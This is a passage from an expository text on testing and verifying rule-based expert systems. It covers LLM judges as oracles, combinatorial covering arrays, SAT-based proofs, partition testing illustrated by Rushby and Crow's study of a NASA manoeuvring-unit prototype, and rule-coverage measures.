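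A strict judge can mark down many harmless answers and still pass a dangerous one. Overall agreement hides this, as the overall score did for the bankruptcy program. If 20 of 10,000 recommendations are dangerous, a judge that approves everything agrees with the clinicians 99.8 per cent of the time. The share of dangerous answers that the judge passes is the figure that matters for safety.

Most of this research concerns free-text answers from other language models. A rule-based adviser's output is usually shorter and more structured, which may make it easier to judge, but testers would have to establish that for their own system. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* notes that models may favour their own output, which matters if developers use the same model to write the rules and judge the results. Adding more judges does not remove the problem,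 since four models can all reach the same wrong verdict.

A tester can measure the judge's miss rate by including in its inputs some recommendations that clinicians have already judged dangerous, much as an engineer puts known faults into a model of a circuit. If the judge passes ten of 100 planted errors, it may also miss real ones, even when it reports none. The planted errors should resemble those the rule base is likely to produce. They should include plausible answers that are wrong only because a rule is missing, since a human reviewer would also find these hardest to spot.

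## The size of the input space and testing combinations of inputs

With a reliable oracle that takes little effort to use, a tester can run thousands of cases, but most expert systems can receive far more inputs than that, because each new question multiplies the number of possible cases. Access-control systems, which apply rules to decide who may open a file or enter a building, are a simple example. *Verification & Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2017, describes 50 yes/no conditions as not unusual for such a system. Fifty conditions give 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 × 10^15. A computer running a million tests a second would need about 36 years to try them all.

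Numeric inputs make the space larger still. If the dosing adviser accepts creatinine as a whole number of micromoles per litre from 20 to 1,500, that one input has 1,481 possible values, so it enlarges the input space about as much as ten or eleven extra yes/no questions. Missing data adds an "unknown" value to every question, and testers need to include it because a rule may treat a blank as a "no". The order of entry also matters if it can change the advice, as it did under the "depth" strategy. A nurse can enter ten facts in 3,628,800 orders.

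| Inputs | Possible cases | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 yes/no | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1 second |
| 30 yes/no | 1.1 × 10^9 | 18 minutes |
| 40 yes/no | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days |
| 50 yes/no | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years |
| 50 yes/no/unknown | 7.2 × 10^23 | 23 billion years |
| 10 yes/no, in any order | 3.7 × 10^9 | 1 hour |

Exhaustive testing is therefore feasible up to perhaps 40 yes/no inputs, if the system runs this fast and a program can check the answers. At 100 tests a second, even 30 inputs take about four months. If a specialist has to spend five minutes judging each answer, ten inputs take 85 hours of work.

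Testers can sometimes reduce the number of cases they need. If the rules only compare creatinine with two thresholds, one value from each of the three ranges may be enough, assuming the system treats all values in a range alike. An output may also depend on only a few of the inputs. If the dose depends on 12 of the adviser's 50 inputs, 4,096 cases cover everything that can affect it. Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues (2018) call this pseudo-exhaustive testing, which they define as testing all combinations of the values on which a decision depends. The tester has to work out which inputs affect the dose from the program's actual rules, because a faulty rule can make the dose depend on an input that nobody intended.

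### Checking a property over every input

A logic solver can sometimes settle a question about all 2^50 inputs in under a second without running the system. An engineer translates the rules into a logical formula and adds the statement that a dangerous output occurs. The solver searches for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they describe a dangerous input the tester can run. If it proves none exist, the dangerous output cannot occur for any input the formula covers.

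Suppose the dosing adviser now has 50 inputs, and the property to check is that it never recommends a full dose when creatinine is high and the kidneys clear the drug. A violation requires both conditions, so the solver can discard every case with normal creatinine, half of the input space, in one step. It can discard the cases in which the kidneys do not clear the drug in the same way. Only rule 3 recommends a full dose, and it requires a severe infection. If the engine can fire rule 3 before rule 2, the solver returns a counterexample with high creatinine, a kidney-cleared drug and a severe infection, without enumerating the combinations of the other 47 inputs.

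In *Detection of dynamic execution errors in IBM system automation's rule-based expert system*, Sinz, Lumpp and colleagues (2002) used this approach on software that starts, stops and restarts applications on clusters of IBM mainframes. They looked for faulty rules that would switch an application's status back and forth forever. The 41 rules they examined could set seven statuses, so they needed 21 proofs, one for each pair of statuses. Each formula had 72 true-or-false variables, and the solver handled each in under a second.

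Seven of the 21 formulas indicated a possible loop. IBM's specialists then identified combinations of inputs that do not occur in practice, and excluding these left three possible loops. The team reproduced all three on a test system. In one, the status alternated between "Degraded" and "Problem". Professional testing and code reviews had missed these faults in a version close to shipment, although Sinz and colleagues concede that they might have been unlikely to appear in use. After IBM corrected the rules, the solver confirmed that no loops of this kind remained.

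The proofs covered only loops between two statuses. Longer loops need further checks, and in the worst case a loop can pass through every state the system can be in. The proofs also did not address whether the rules lead to the right status.

Solvers can also handle numbers. Berstel and Leconte's *Using Constraints to Verify Properties of Rule Programs* gives the example of an online shop with three rules. Gold customers get 10 percentage points of discount on carts worth $2,000 or more, Platinum customers get 15 points on carts worth $1,000 or more, and Gold customers aged 60 or over become Platinum. A 60-year-old Gold customer with a $2,000 cart receives 15 per cent if the upgrade rule fires first and 25 per cent if the Gold discount does. The solver finds this conflict from the conditions "age at least 60" and "value at least 2,000", without listing every age and cart value.

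Such a result is reliable only if the formula accurately represents both the rules and the inference engine, including its conflict resolution. Berstel and Leconte model the priorities that users give to rules but ignore arbitrary tie-breakers, such as a rule's name. Their method can therefore raise a false alarm by reporting a conflict even if the real engine always fires the rules in the same order. Assuming an order that the engine does not follow is more dangerous, because an engineer could then prove an unsafe system safe.

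The excluded inputs are another weakness. IBM's specialists may have been right about what never occurs, but a broken sensor or a typing mistake can produce combinations that specialists think are impossible. A safety argument needs either evidence for each exclusion or a separate check that rejects those inputs before they reach the rules. The solver may also fail to reach an answer because some formulas are very hard to solve, though Sinz and colleagues found that this was infrequent in practice.

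When these assumptions hold, a proof supports a "never" claim better than any feasible number of tests. It suits a minimum competency requirement, but it cannot establish whether a diagnosis is good. Testers must still run the real system to confirm that it behaves as the formula predicts.

### Covering combinations of inputs

Engineers cannot always write such a formula, for example because a commercial shell does not document how its engine works. They can then use t-way combination testing, which has a more modest goal: for every group of t inputs, every combination of their values must occur in at least one test. A table of tests that achieves this is called a covering array. The one below covers all two-way combinations of three inputs to the dosing adviser.

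| Test | Creatinine high | Kidneys clear the drug | Infection severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of yes and no, so four tests cover all 12 two-way combinations, while exhaustive testing would take eight tests. But the table leaves out the dangerous case, in which all three answers are yes. Swapping every yes and no would produce another valid two-way array that includes this case, so two-way testing would find the failure only by chance. Three-way testing would always include it, but with only three inputs, three-way testing is the same as exhaustive testing.

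The savings appear when there are many inputs. Fifty yes/no inputs form 19,600 groups of three, each with eight combinations of values, for a total of 156,800 three-way combinations. Each test covers one combination from every group, or 19,600 at once. Kuhn, Hu and colleagues, in *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing*, report that 36 tests cover all 156,800. The number of tests grows slowly as inputs are added, to 45 for 100 inputs and 57 for 300.

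Stronger arrays and inputs with more values require more tests. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to v^t log n, where n is the number of inputs, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the array's strength, meaning the number of inputs in each combination it covers. Four-way coverage of 50 inputs takes 98 tests if each input is yes/no and 9,393 if each has six values.

The 36 tests achieve 100 per cent coverage of three-way combinations but include only about three in every 100 trillion possible inputs. A coverage figure means little unless the tester states what it counts. Testers can also measure the combinations covered by tests they already have. NIST's *Coverage examples* lists a spacecraft control system whose conventionally designed tests covered 94 per cent of two-way combinations but only 54 per cent of five-way ones.

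Tools such as NIST's ACTS and Microsoft's PICT generate covering arrays and let the tester exclude impossible combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) counts a test as valid only if it satisfies these constraints. In one of its examples, the constraints remove two of 36 possible cases. Excluding a combination makes sense when it cannot occur, such as a browser running on an operating system that does not support it. In an expert system, a pregnant patient recorded as male may be a contradiction, but a clerk can still enter it. The safety tester should test such cases separately to check that the system rejects them.

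*Do Judge a Test by its Cover* (Goldstein, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) explains that classical combination testing applies only to programs with a fixed list of inputs, each with finitely many values. It does not cover the order in which a user enters those inputs, which matters for interactive systems. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* lists separate work on sequences of events, published in 2012 and 2023. The simplest version needs only two runs, since entering the facts in one order and then in reverse puts every pair of facts in both orders.

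### How many inputs interact in real failures

The choice of t depends on how many inputs must take particular values together to cause a failure. NIST researchers studied past failures to find this number, including 15 years of US medical device recalls. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. This failure depends on two inputs, so any two-way array that included both conditions would have triggered it.

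According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, studies concluded that two-way testing could find 50 to 97 per cent of faults, and a study of recalls found one error involving four values. In 2016, NIST summarised the evidence as showing that most interaction faults involve one or two variables, progressively fewer involve three or more, and nobody had reported a failure involving more than six. *Access Control Policy Tool ACPT* calls this pattern the interaction rule.

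This is a good reason to expect three-way or four-way tests to find many faults, but it is weak support for a "never" claim. The counts come from failures that somebody noticed and traced to a cause. A failure that needs ten particular values would be rare and hard to diagnose, so it is less likely to be counted.

Failures in expert systems may depend on more inputs at once than failures in average software, because expert systems combine a lot of evidence in a single decision. For example, MYCIN's early formula for combining evidence went wrong when eight or nine rules supported a conclusion and one opposed it, so the failure probably took more than six findings to trigger.

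An array can still catch a larger interaction by chance. If the 36 three-way tests behaved like random ones, their chance of including a particular combination of yes/no values would be about 90 per cent for four values, 43 per cent for six and 3.5 per cent for ten. Those odds are useful for finding ordinary faults, but they are not enough to show that a lethal combination cannot occur.

### Separate tests for "grant" and "deny"

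For access control, NIST uses the structure of the rules to obtain a guarantee that does not depend on past failures. The engineer first rewrites each rule as a list of alternatives, called terms. Each term is a set of conditions that must all hold. For example, a system might grant access to anyone who is an employee and a US citizen, or who is an auditor. This rule has one term with two conditions and another with one, so k, the largest number of conditions in any term, is two.

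The tester then builds two sets of tests. Each "grant" test satisfies exactly one term, so the employee who is a citizen must not also be an auditor, because the system would grant an auditor access even if the employee term were faulty. The "deny" tests are a k-way covering array that excludes every case satisfying the rule. If a programmer forgot to check citizenship, the "deny" tests would reveal the error, because one of those tests must include an employee who is not a citizen.

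The tester does not need a separate oracle, because every test in the first set should produce "grant" and every test in the second "deny". This is useful because NIST's *Automated Test Generation*, a page updated in March 2026, describes generated inputs as having little value without expected results. For 20 rules with four terms each, 50 yes/no attributes and k = 3, Kuhn, Hu and colleagues calculate 80 "grant" tests and 720 "deny" tests (one 36-test array per rule).

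NIST states that the two test sets together detect every added, deleted or altered condition in faults involving up to k conditions, but they may miss faults involving more. The method also relies on the system denying access only after trying every "grant" rule, and many expert systems don't have this fixed structure. *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing* says the method is practical only for k below seven.

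The method extends to systems with more than two outputs, with a positive and a negative test set for each output. For the dosing adviser, the negative set for "full dose" would matter most, since a full dose in any of those tests would be wrong. But the expected results come from the written rules, so the tests check only that the program implements those rules correctly and would miss an exception that the experts forgot. Developers without a separate specification could derive the tests from an independently written minimum competency requirement, but the guarantee would still apply only to faults that involve no more than k inputs.

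### Why chained rules weaken the guarantee

Suppose the dosing adviser withholds a drug if kidney function is poor, liver function is poor and the patient is frail, and it derives each of these findings from three different yes/no inputs. Each rule has at most three conditions, but the decision depends on nine inputs. A tester who chose k = 3 by looking at the rules one at a time might not exercise the whole path. Only one of the 512 combinations of the nine inputs makes all three findings true, and 36 random tests would have about a 7 per cent chance of including it.

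The tester therefore has to trace each path back to the original inputs before counting the conditions in a term. This can make the method impractical, because nine conditions exceed its limit of six and the number of terms also multiplies. If the system has two alternative rules for reaching each of the three findings, the expanded rule has eight terms.

Testers can use fewer tests by adapting a method from circuit testing, where engineers divide a circuit into segments and test each one exhaustively. The tester could enter the intermediate findings directly and test each of the four rules on all eight combinations of its conditions, which takes 32 tests instead of 512. However, those tests would miss a fault in how the rules connect, such as an extra rule that bypasses the frailty finding, or a conflict that arises only when several paths are active at once.

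### Quasi-exhaustive test sets

Developers who rely on a panel of specialists need a much smaller set of tests. In *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000) describe a method that Abel and Gonzalez developed with them in the 1990s. It starts with a "quasi-exhaustive" set of test cases (QUEST), meant to be functionally equivalent to an exhaustive one, and reduces it to a "reasonable" set (REST).

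To build the first set, the tester works out which inputs each output depends on and finds the critical values, the values at which an input can change the output. Suppose the adviser's dose depends on six of its 50 inputs: creatinine with two critical values, age with one, and four yes/no questions. The critical values divide creatinine into three ranges and age into two, and the four questions have 16 possible sets of answers, so 3 × 2 × 16 = 96 cases cover every combination of ranges and answers.

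Even 96 cases may be too many, because Knauf and colleagues have the specialists solve each case and then anonymously rate every solution, including the system's. With five specialists and one system, each specialist could face 576 ratings. The tester therefore uses validation criteria to select a smaller set. For a safety argument, the tester might keep every case in which a full dose would be dangerous and only a sample of the rest. Cutting the 96 cases to 20 would leave each specialist at most 120 ratings, but the tests would miss any failure confined to the other 76 cases.

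The reduced test set is reliable only if the tester has identified the right critical values. If the tester takes them from the existing rules and those rules have no separate threshold for children, the test set may include no children, and the panel would then never see a wrong dose for a child. The tester can reduce this risk by adding critical values from clinical guidelines and reports of past accidents, so that the tests do not depend only on the developers' view of what matters. Even then, the 96 cases are equivalent to exhaustive testing only if the system treats all values between neighbouring critical values alike.

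## Dividing inputs into classes, with a NASA system as example

Partition testing assumes that a system treats a whole range of values alike. The tester divides the input space into classes, or subdomains, whose members the system should handle in the same way, and runs a few members of each. Suppose the dosing adviser must reduce the dose of a kidney-cleared drug when creatinine is above 150 micromoles per litre (an invented threshold). One class runs from 20 to 150 and the other from 151 to 1,500. The tester might choose 90 and 400, then add 150 and 151 to test the boundary. If a developer wrote "150 or more" instead of "more than 150", the adviser would wrongly reduce the dose at exactly 150, and only the test at 150 would reveal the mistake.

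Testers can use almost any information to divide inputs into classes. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, mention the specification, the code, the development process, and the programmers' suspicions. A tester can also combine these sources, for example by dividing the inputs that require a certain feature according to whether they use a suspect part of the code.

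### When one test is enough for a class

In *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) proposed revealing subdomains. A revealing subdomain is a class in which the program handles either every input correctly or none of them, so a single test shows whether the program is correct for the whole class. With the developer's mistake, the adviser's class from 20 to 150 is not revealing, because the adviser fails at 150 but gives the right dose for the other 130 values.

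Showing that a class is revealing is generally as hard as proving the program correct on that class. Hamlet and Taylor's analysis helps explain why. A tester could group the adviser's inputs by both the dose they require and the dose the adviser gives. Each class would then be uniform. For example, every input that requires a reduced dose but gets a full one is a failure. However, the tester cannot pick a test from that class without already knowing of a failure. Entering 400 and seeing a reduced dose shows only that some inputs get the right answer. To rule out failures, the tester has to show that the class of wrongly treated inputs is empty, which would prove the program correct without any tests.

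The task is much easier for one specified error, because the tester can work out which inputs that error would affect. If the adviser's only rule for reducing the dose were missing, every input from 151 to 1,500 would get the wrong dose. The class is therefore revealing for that error, and one correct answer at 400 shows that the rule is not missing. The same test would not detect an extra rule that wrongly restores the full dose above 1,000. A failed test shows that the program contains some error, but not necessarily the one the tester had in mind.

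### The manoeuvring unit and its rules

In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) applied this method to a program for NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit. The unit was a backpack with 24 nitrogen thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside a spacecraft. The astronaut used one hand controller to move in a straight line and another to rotate, and gyroscopes could hold the unit's attitude automatically. Two sets of control electronics, sides A and B, each controlled 12 thrusters. The two sides normally worked together in "primary" mode, but either could fly the unit alone in "backup" mode.

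When something went wrong, the pilot had to find the faulty side by hand. McDonnell Douglas built a prototype in CLIPS to automate this. Of its 104 rules, 73 encoded the correct thruster settings, 14 handled recovery, seven checked the tanks and thrusters, and ten printed messages or ran the demonstration.

The prototype compared each command with the resulting thruster signals. For example, when the pilot manually commanded a pitch in the positive direction in primary mode, side A should turn on two particular thrusters and side B none. If side A's signals differed from this pattern, a rule marked side A as suspect. The program then tested both sides in backup mode, starting with the suspect one. If both worked, it chose the side that had not failed originally. If only one worked, it chose that one, and if neither did, it told the pilot to call for help.

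The rules tested only for mismatches, so the program treated a side as healthy whenever no fault rule fired. It therefore could not distinguish a side that had passed its check from one that no rule had checked.

### Deriving the eleven classes

Rushby and Crow first grouped inputs by the path they took through the rules. They counted eleven path classes: inputs with no command, inputs with a command, cases where both sides worked in primary mode, and eight kinds of recovery. There were eight kinds of recovery because backup mode had four possible results (both sides work, neither works, only A works, only B works), and for each result different rules ran depending on which side the program suspected first.

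They then made a separate list of classes from the documentation alone, using part of the method Ostrand and Balcer describe in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*. In this method, the tester lists the functions that can be tested separately, identifies the inputs that matter to each, divides these into cases and notes any constraints between them. This produced ten classes, five for each side: manual control in primary mode, gyroscope control in primary mode, manual control in backup mode, gyroscope control in backup mode, and fault identification with recovery.

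The final classes should be the intersections of the two lists. Weyuker and Ostrand had suggested that errors were most likely where the lists disagreed. Rushby and Crow found that many distinctions in the documentation did not affect the program's path. For example, the program processed every primary-mode failure the same way, whether the command came from a hand controller or a gyroscope. After merging such cases and separating single commands from multiple ones, they again had eleven classes, slightly different from the first eleven.

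They wrote a program to generate the tests and ran thousands of cases. They ran what they called exhaustive tests on seven classes, trying every combination of a chosen number of active thrusters. They ran two to five cases in each of the other four classes, which were mostly mirror images of classes already tested. The 24 on/off signals have about 16.8 million combinations for each command, so thousands of tests could not have covered them all.

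| Input class | Number of classes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 1 | Infinite loop |
| More than one command | 1 | Both sides accepted as healthy without a check |
| One command, both sides work in primary mode | 1 | Correct |
| One command, primary fault, both sides work in backup mode | 2 | Correct |
| One command, primary fault, neither side works in backup mode | 2 | Correct |
| One command, primary fault, only the suspect side works in backup mode | 2 | Premature fault report |
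| One command, primary fault, only the other side works in backup mode | 2 | Correct |

The program behaved wrongly in four of the eleven classes. That proportion is not a failure rate, because the classes differ greatly in size and in how often their inputs would occur in flight.

### What went wrong in four classes

A thruster that fires without a command is an obvious sign of a fault. The prototype had rules for inputs with no command, but they sent it into an infinite loop, so it never reported the fault. A tester who used only the commands a pilot might give would probably not have thought to test the system without one.

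The failure with multiple commands was harder to notice because the program appeared to work normally. Rushby and Crow printed the log of one such run, in which they entered commands to move down and to pitch together but turned on only one of the two side A thrusters needed to move down. The program fired five rules and, without any warning, printed that sides A and B were on and that the test case was complete.

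The documentation assumed that only one command would arrive at a time, but the program never checked this. No rule covered multiple commands, so no fault rule fired and the program accepted whatever the thrusters were doing. The logged case also had automatic attitude hold switched on while the gyroscopes were off. The rules for manual commands did not cover that combination either, so the program would not have checked the thrusters even with a single command.

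Measuring rule coverage could not have exposed this failure, because the fault was a missing rule. A tester could fire all 104 rules without ever entering two commands at once. A tester following the documentation would not have tried this input either, because the documentation excluded it. But the real manoeuvring unit accepted simultaneous commands to move and rotate in normal operation, so an astronaut could have triggered the failure just by flying. Testers therefore also need to enter inputs that the documentation excludes. Rushby and Crow's own BASIC version of the program printed an error message for both multiple commands and the inconsistent gyroscope setting.

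Whether the behaviour counted as a failure depended on the requirements, which Rushby and Crow had to reconstruct partly from the code. Their reconstruction included an exception under which the program should declare a side healthy, without examining it, if more than one command was present. The program was correct by that requirement, but they still listed the behaviour among its errors because they thought a system should not appear to operate normally when its basic assumptions do not hold.

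The premature reports arose when the suspect side worked in backup mode. The program then reported a "coupled" failure, which is meant for cases where both sides work in backup mode, before it had tested the second side. The report was correct only if the second side also worked in backup mode. When the report was false, the program still went on to test the second side and recover properly, so a tester who compared only the final configuration with the expected one would have passed these cases. However, a pilot might act on the first message.

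### Faults that the classes did not expose

Rushby and Crow found what may be the most dangerous fault while trying to understand the code. They could not work out why the program detected backup-mode failures at all. When it switched a suspect side to backup mode, the rule that declared the side good and the rules that checked its thrusters became applicable at the same time. The program gave the right answer only if the checking rules fired first.

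The checking rules did fire first, but only because they came earlier in the file. The checking and recovery rules had equal priority, and according to its documentation, CLIPS did not guarantee the order of such rules when the same fact activated them. Rushby and Crow moved the recovery rules ahead of the checking rules and ran a case in which side A was faulty in both modes. The program marked side A as suspect but then reported it fit for use without ever testing it in backup mode.

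No choice of inputs would have revealed this as long as every test used the same file and the same version of CLIPS. The results therefore applied only to that combination, and a new release of the inference engine could have invalidated them even if the rules stayed the same. Rushby and Crow recommended a testing mode for CLIPS that would put rules of equal priority in random order when the same fact activated them. A tester could then repeat each case several times and look for different answers.

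The classes were also less uniform than they appeared. Rushby and Crow inspected the code and found that four gyroscope rules, all for positive roll, required automatic attitude hold to be off, while every other gyroscope rule required it to be on. The program would therefore probably miss a thruster fault during an automatic roll in that direction but catch a similar fault during an automatic pitch. Both inputs belonged to the same class, so a test of one could pass while a test of the other failed. Rushby and Crow had left errors in the encoded thruster settings out of their class analysis because they expected static checks to find them. The classes were revealing only for a short list of errors, such as failing to notice that both sides were bad.

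### How far the study applies to other expert systems

McDonnell Douglas had intended the program only as a demonstration prototype and had not tested it exhaustively. It modelled a much simplified unit and assumed that at most one component would fail at a time. Faults were therefore to be expected, which is partly why Rushby and Crow chose it. They ignored its seven rules for tanks and thrusters, which were too rudimentary to analyse usefully.

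They concluded that the system was barely artificial intelligence. It looked up expected signals in what amounted to a table and followed a fixed procedure, with none of the heuristic search they considered typical of expert systems. They rewrote the 97 rules they had studied, nearly 1,500 lines of CLIPS, in about 100 lines of BASIC. They thought rule-based languages were a poor choice for such a procedural task and that this mismatch caused some of the problems, especially the dependence on rule order.

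The system's simplicity probably made partition testing look easier than it usually is. Two people could list every recovery path by hand because only a few conditions determined the path. The list would be much longer for a medical rule base that combines dozens of findings, and its classes would be more likely to mix inputs the system handles correctly with inputs it doesn't. But a rule base of any size can have the fault that caused the multiple-command failure, which combined an unchecked assumption with a lack of output when no rule applied. The dosing adviser would have this fault if it treated the absence of a warning as approval of a full dose.

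### Does partition testing find more failures than random testing?

If the classes are not revealing, a tester might do just as well by picking inputs at random. Researchers have compared the two methods by calculating the chance that each finds at least one failure. These comparisons usually assume that random testing is equally likely to pick any input, but to estimate the failure rate in service, testers need to draw inputs as they occur in real use.

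If a fraction θ of all inputs cause failures, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n. In partition testing, each class i has its own failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, which all pass with probability (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. The product of these probabilities over all classes is the chance of finding no failures, and 1 minus that product is the chance of finding at least one.

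Suppose the dosing adviser has 10,000 possible inputs and fails on 100 of them. The tester creates nine classes for special groups, such as patients on dialysis, with 100 inputs each, and puts the other 9,100 inputs in a routine class. The test results depend on where the failures are and how the tester distributes the tests among the classes.

| Tests | Random testing | Partition testing, failures fill one special class | Partition testing, all failures in the routine class |
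|---|---|---|---|
| 10, one per class | 9.6% | 100% | 1.1% |
| 100, with 91 in the routine class and one in each special class | 63.4% | 100% | 63.4% |

With one test per class, partition testing is certain to find the failures if every input in a special class causes one, but random testing is almost nine times as likely to find them if they are scattered through the routine class. Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all the classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests.

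The second row of the table uses proportional sampling, which gives each class tests in proportion to its size. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, collect proofs that this makes partition testing at least as good as random testing regardless of which inputs cause failures, and that no other allocation guarantees this for every program. If exact proportions would require fractions of a test, they suggest starting with one test per class and repeatedly adding a test to the class with the lowest share of its inputs tested. The benefit can be small. In experiments with errors planted in published programs, a version with equal-sized classes and one test in each was about 7.5 per cent more effective than random testing on average, and 27 per cent more effective at best.

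The guarantee is useful to a tester who does not know where the failures are, but it does not account for how serious each failure is. In the example, proportional sampling gives dialysis patients one test in 100. If a wrong dose is far more dangerous for them than for other patients, a safety tester has good reason to run many more tests for them. To avoid weakening the search for failures in the routine class, the tester can add these tests to a proportional set instead of taking them from that class.

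### Knowing where to look

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos found in simulations that partition testing was only slightly better than random testing with the same number of tests. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests, so random testing could take less work overall if the classes were hard to define. Hamlet and Taylor wanted to know why partition testing had done so poorly. They varied the assumptions and found that random testing remained at least 80 per cent as effective as partition testing in every case they tried with that model.

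Hamlet and Taylor then changed the model so that failures could be concentrated in classes that random tests seldom reached. When each of these classes had at least a 1 per cent chance of failing on every input, and the overall failure rate was low, partition testing was clearly better, but random testing was better when the chance was 0.1 per cent. Making the classes more uniform had much less effect. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage by sampling more heavily where failures are likely, so merely covering every feature of a program may add little.

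Later work was more favourable to partition testing. Gutjahr (1999) argued that the earlier comparisons had favoured random testing by assuming that the failure rate of each class was known. Suppose there are two classes of equal size and the tester knows that one of them fails on every input, but not which. One test in each class is certain to find a failure, while two random tests miss it a quarter of the time because both land in the good class. If instead half the inputs in each class failed, both methods would have a 75 per cent chance of finding a failure. The tester would expect a failure rate of one half in each class in both cases, but partition testing does better only in the first, where the true rates are uncertain. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also reports that some of the earlier conclusions about partition testing's inefficiency were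 incorrect.

Zualkernan and Lin also studied the question for expert systems in *An Analysis of Output-Based Partition Testing for Heuristic Classification Expert Systems*. They simulated systems that, like MYCIN, choose from a fixed hierarchy of answers, and divided the inputs into classes, one for each group of answers. Running the same number of tests in every class found about as many failures as random testing, but found them in up to 11 per cent more of the classes. Allocating tests according to the number of failures in each class found up to 47 per cent more failures, but usually in fewer classes. This allocation is also unrealistic, because the tester would have to know how many failures each class contains.

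Zualkernan and Lin used their results to criticise the deliberate variety of cases in MYCIN's meningitis evaluation. They estimated that it would have raised the chance of finding at least one failure by only 2 to 7 per cent, and judged it no real improvement on random selection. However, the average failure rate in their simulated systems was at least one third. At that rate, ten random tests have a 98 per cent chance of finding a failure, so no other method could do much better. The simulations are weak evidence about a mature system with rare failures. They also do not measure the benefit of making sure that the tests include a fungal case, which a safety tester would want even if most failures were elsewhere.

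Hamlet and Taylor proposed suspicion testing, which concentrates tests on the parts of a program most likely to be wrong. Their list includes routines that were written by the least experienced programmer, have a history of failure, were changed late in the design, or make a designer or programmer uneasy. For an expert system, the equivalents might be rules that specialists disputed, exceptions added after a trial, and groups of rules that several people have edited.

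They also thought that classes drawn from the specification were particularly good at exposing missing logic, and that partition testing was the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to appear in random tests. For instance, a tester can start from an accident, such as an overdose in a patient with kidney failure, work back to the conditions that could produce it, and make those conditions a class.

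Passing such tests is still weak evidence of a low failure rate. Once developers have corrected the faults exposed by tests of a suspicious class, the same tests have little further significance. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that one passed test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less often than about once in 25 uses, and that choosing the classes cleverly does not improve this figure.

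## Measuring how much of the rule base the tests exercise

Tests chosen from the specification can leave large parts of a rule base unused. If none of 200 test patients is on dialysis, a score of 98 per cent gives no information about the dialysis rules. Barr (1999) warns in *Applications of rule-base coverage measures to expert system evaluation* that developers usually present such scores as if they applied to the whole rule base. Coverage measures show which rules, and which combinations of rules, the tests have used.

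### A graph in place of a flow of control

The code of a conventional program sets out the order in which its statements run, so a tester can draw it as a flow graph and check how much of the graph the tests reach. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run at least once. A stronger measure requires the tests to produce both outcomes of every decision, and path coverage requires them to follow every route through the program. In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of North American work, Preece notes that even path coverage is not foolproof, because one test can reveal an error that another test on the same path misses.

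These measures do not transfer directly to a rule base. *Using Rule Structure to Evaluate the Completeness of Rule-Based System Testing* notes that they do not account for a flow of control that depends on the data. Measuring statement coverage of the engine would not help much either, because a few cases might run most of the engine's code while firing only a small part of the rule base.

Testers therefore draw a dependency graph. In the simplest version, each rule is a node, and an arrow runs from one rule to another if the conclusion of the first matches a condition of the second. In the three-rule dosing adviser, an arrow runs from rule 1, which infers poor kidney function from high creatinine, to rule 2, which reduces the dose if kidney function is poor. Rule 3 has no arrows, because it depends only on an input and no other rule uses its conclusion.

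An arrow shows only that one rule might help another to fire. Preece gives the example of two rules, "if P, then Q and not R" and "if Q and R, then S". An arrow connects them because both mention Q, but firing the first prevents the second from firing. The simple graph also doesn't show whether a rule with two incoming arrows needs both or only one. A tester who read paths straight off the graph would waste time looking for inputs to exercise chains that can never occur.

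### Rule coverage and rule-outcome coverage

Rule coverage is the share of rules that fire at least once during the tests. If the tests fire 150 of 200 rules, rule coverage is 75 per cent. The list of the 50 unfired rules is more useful than the percentage, because each rule on it needs a test, can never fire, or is unnecessary.

Rule-outcome coverage is the counterpart of testing both outcomes of a decision. It counts two outcomes for each rule, one where the rule's conditions hold in a test and one where they do not. If a developer forgets a condition, a rule meant for dialysis patients might fire for everyone. Any test would then give the rule full rule coverage, but its rule-outcome coverage could not exceed half, which should prompt the tester to ask why it always fires.

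Current tools tend to report the simpler measures. The scenario-testing tool for Drools, an open-source rule engine, reports the share of rules that fired. Open Policy Agent, which applies access rules, can list the lines of a policy that its tests reached. Even simple targets can expose weak tests. The standard test suite for Chem, a rule-based program that models fluid flow, did not reach the lowest of three levels of coverage.

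### Barr's five criteria

Barr's graph is more detailed. It has separate nodes for inputs, each "and" and "or" in the rules, intermediate conclusions such as poor kidney function, and final conclusions such as a reduced dose. The tester can see which parts of a rule the tests used, as well as whether the rule fired. Barr proposed five criteria for judging a set of tests using this graph.

| Criterion | What the tests must do |
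|---|---|
| Each-class | Reach every final conclusion |
| Each-hypoth | Reach every intermediate conclusion as well |
| Each-class-every-sub | For each intermediate conclusion that can lead to a final conclusion, reach the final conclusion through it |
| Each-class-every-finding | For each input that can lead to a final conclusion, reach the final conclusion through it |
| All-edges | Use every link in the graph |

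Barr thought every developer should satisfy at least Each-class. All-edges is the strongest, and tests that satisfy it normally satisfy the other four, except when the rule base has conditions of the form "any three of the following five".

Barr's tool, TRUBAC, runs the tests and lists the links they did not cover. If no recorded case covers a link, the tester can use the graph to construct a case that does and show it to an expert. The rules probably contain an error if the expert says that no such patient could exist.

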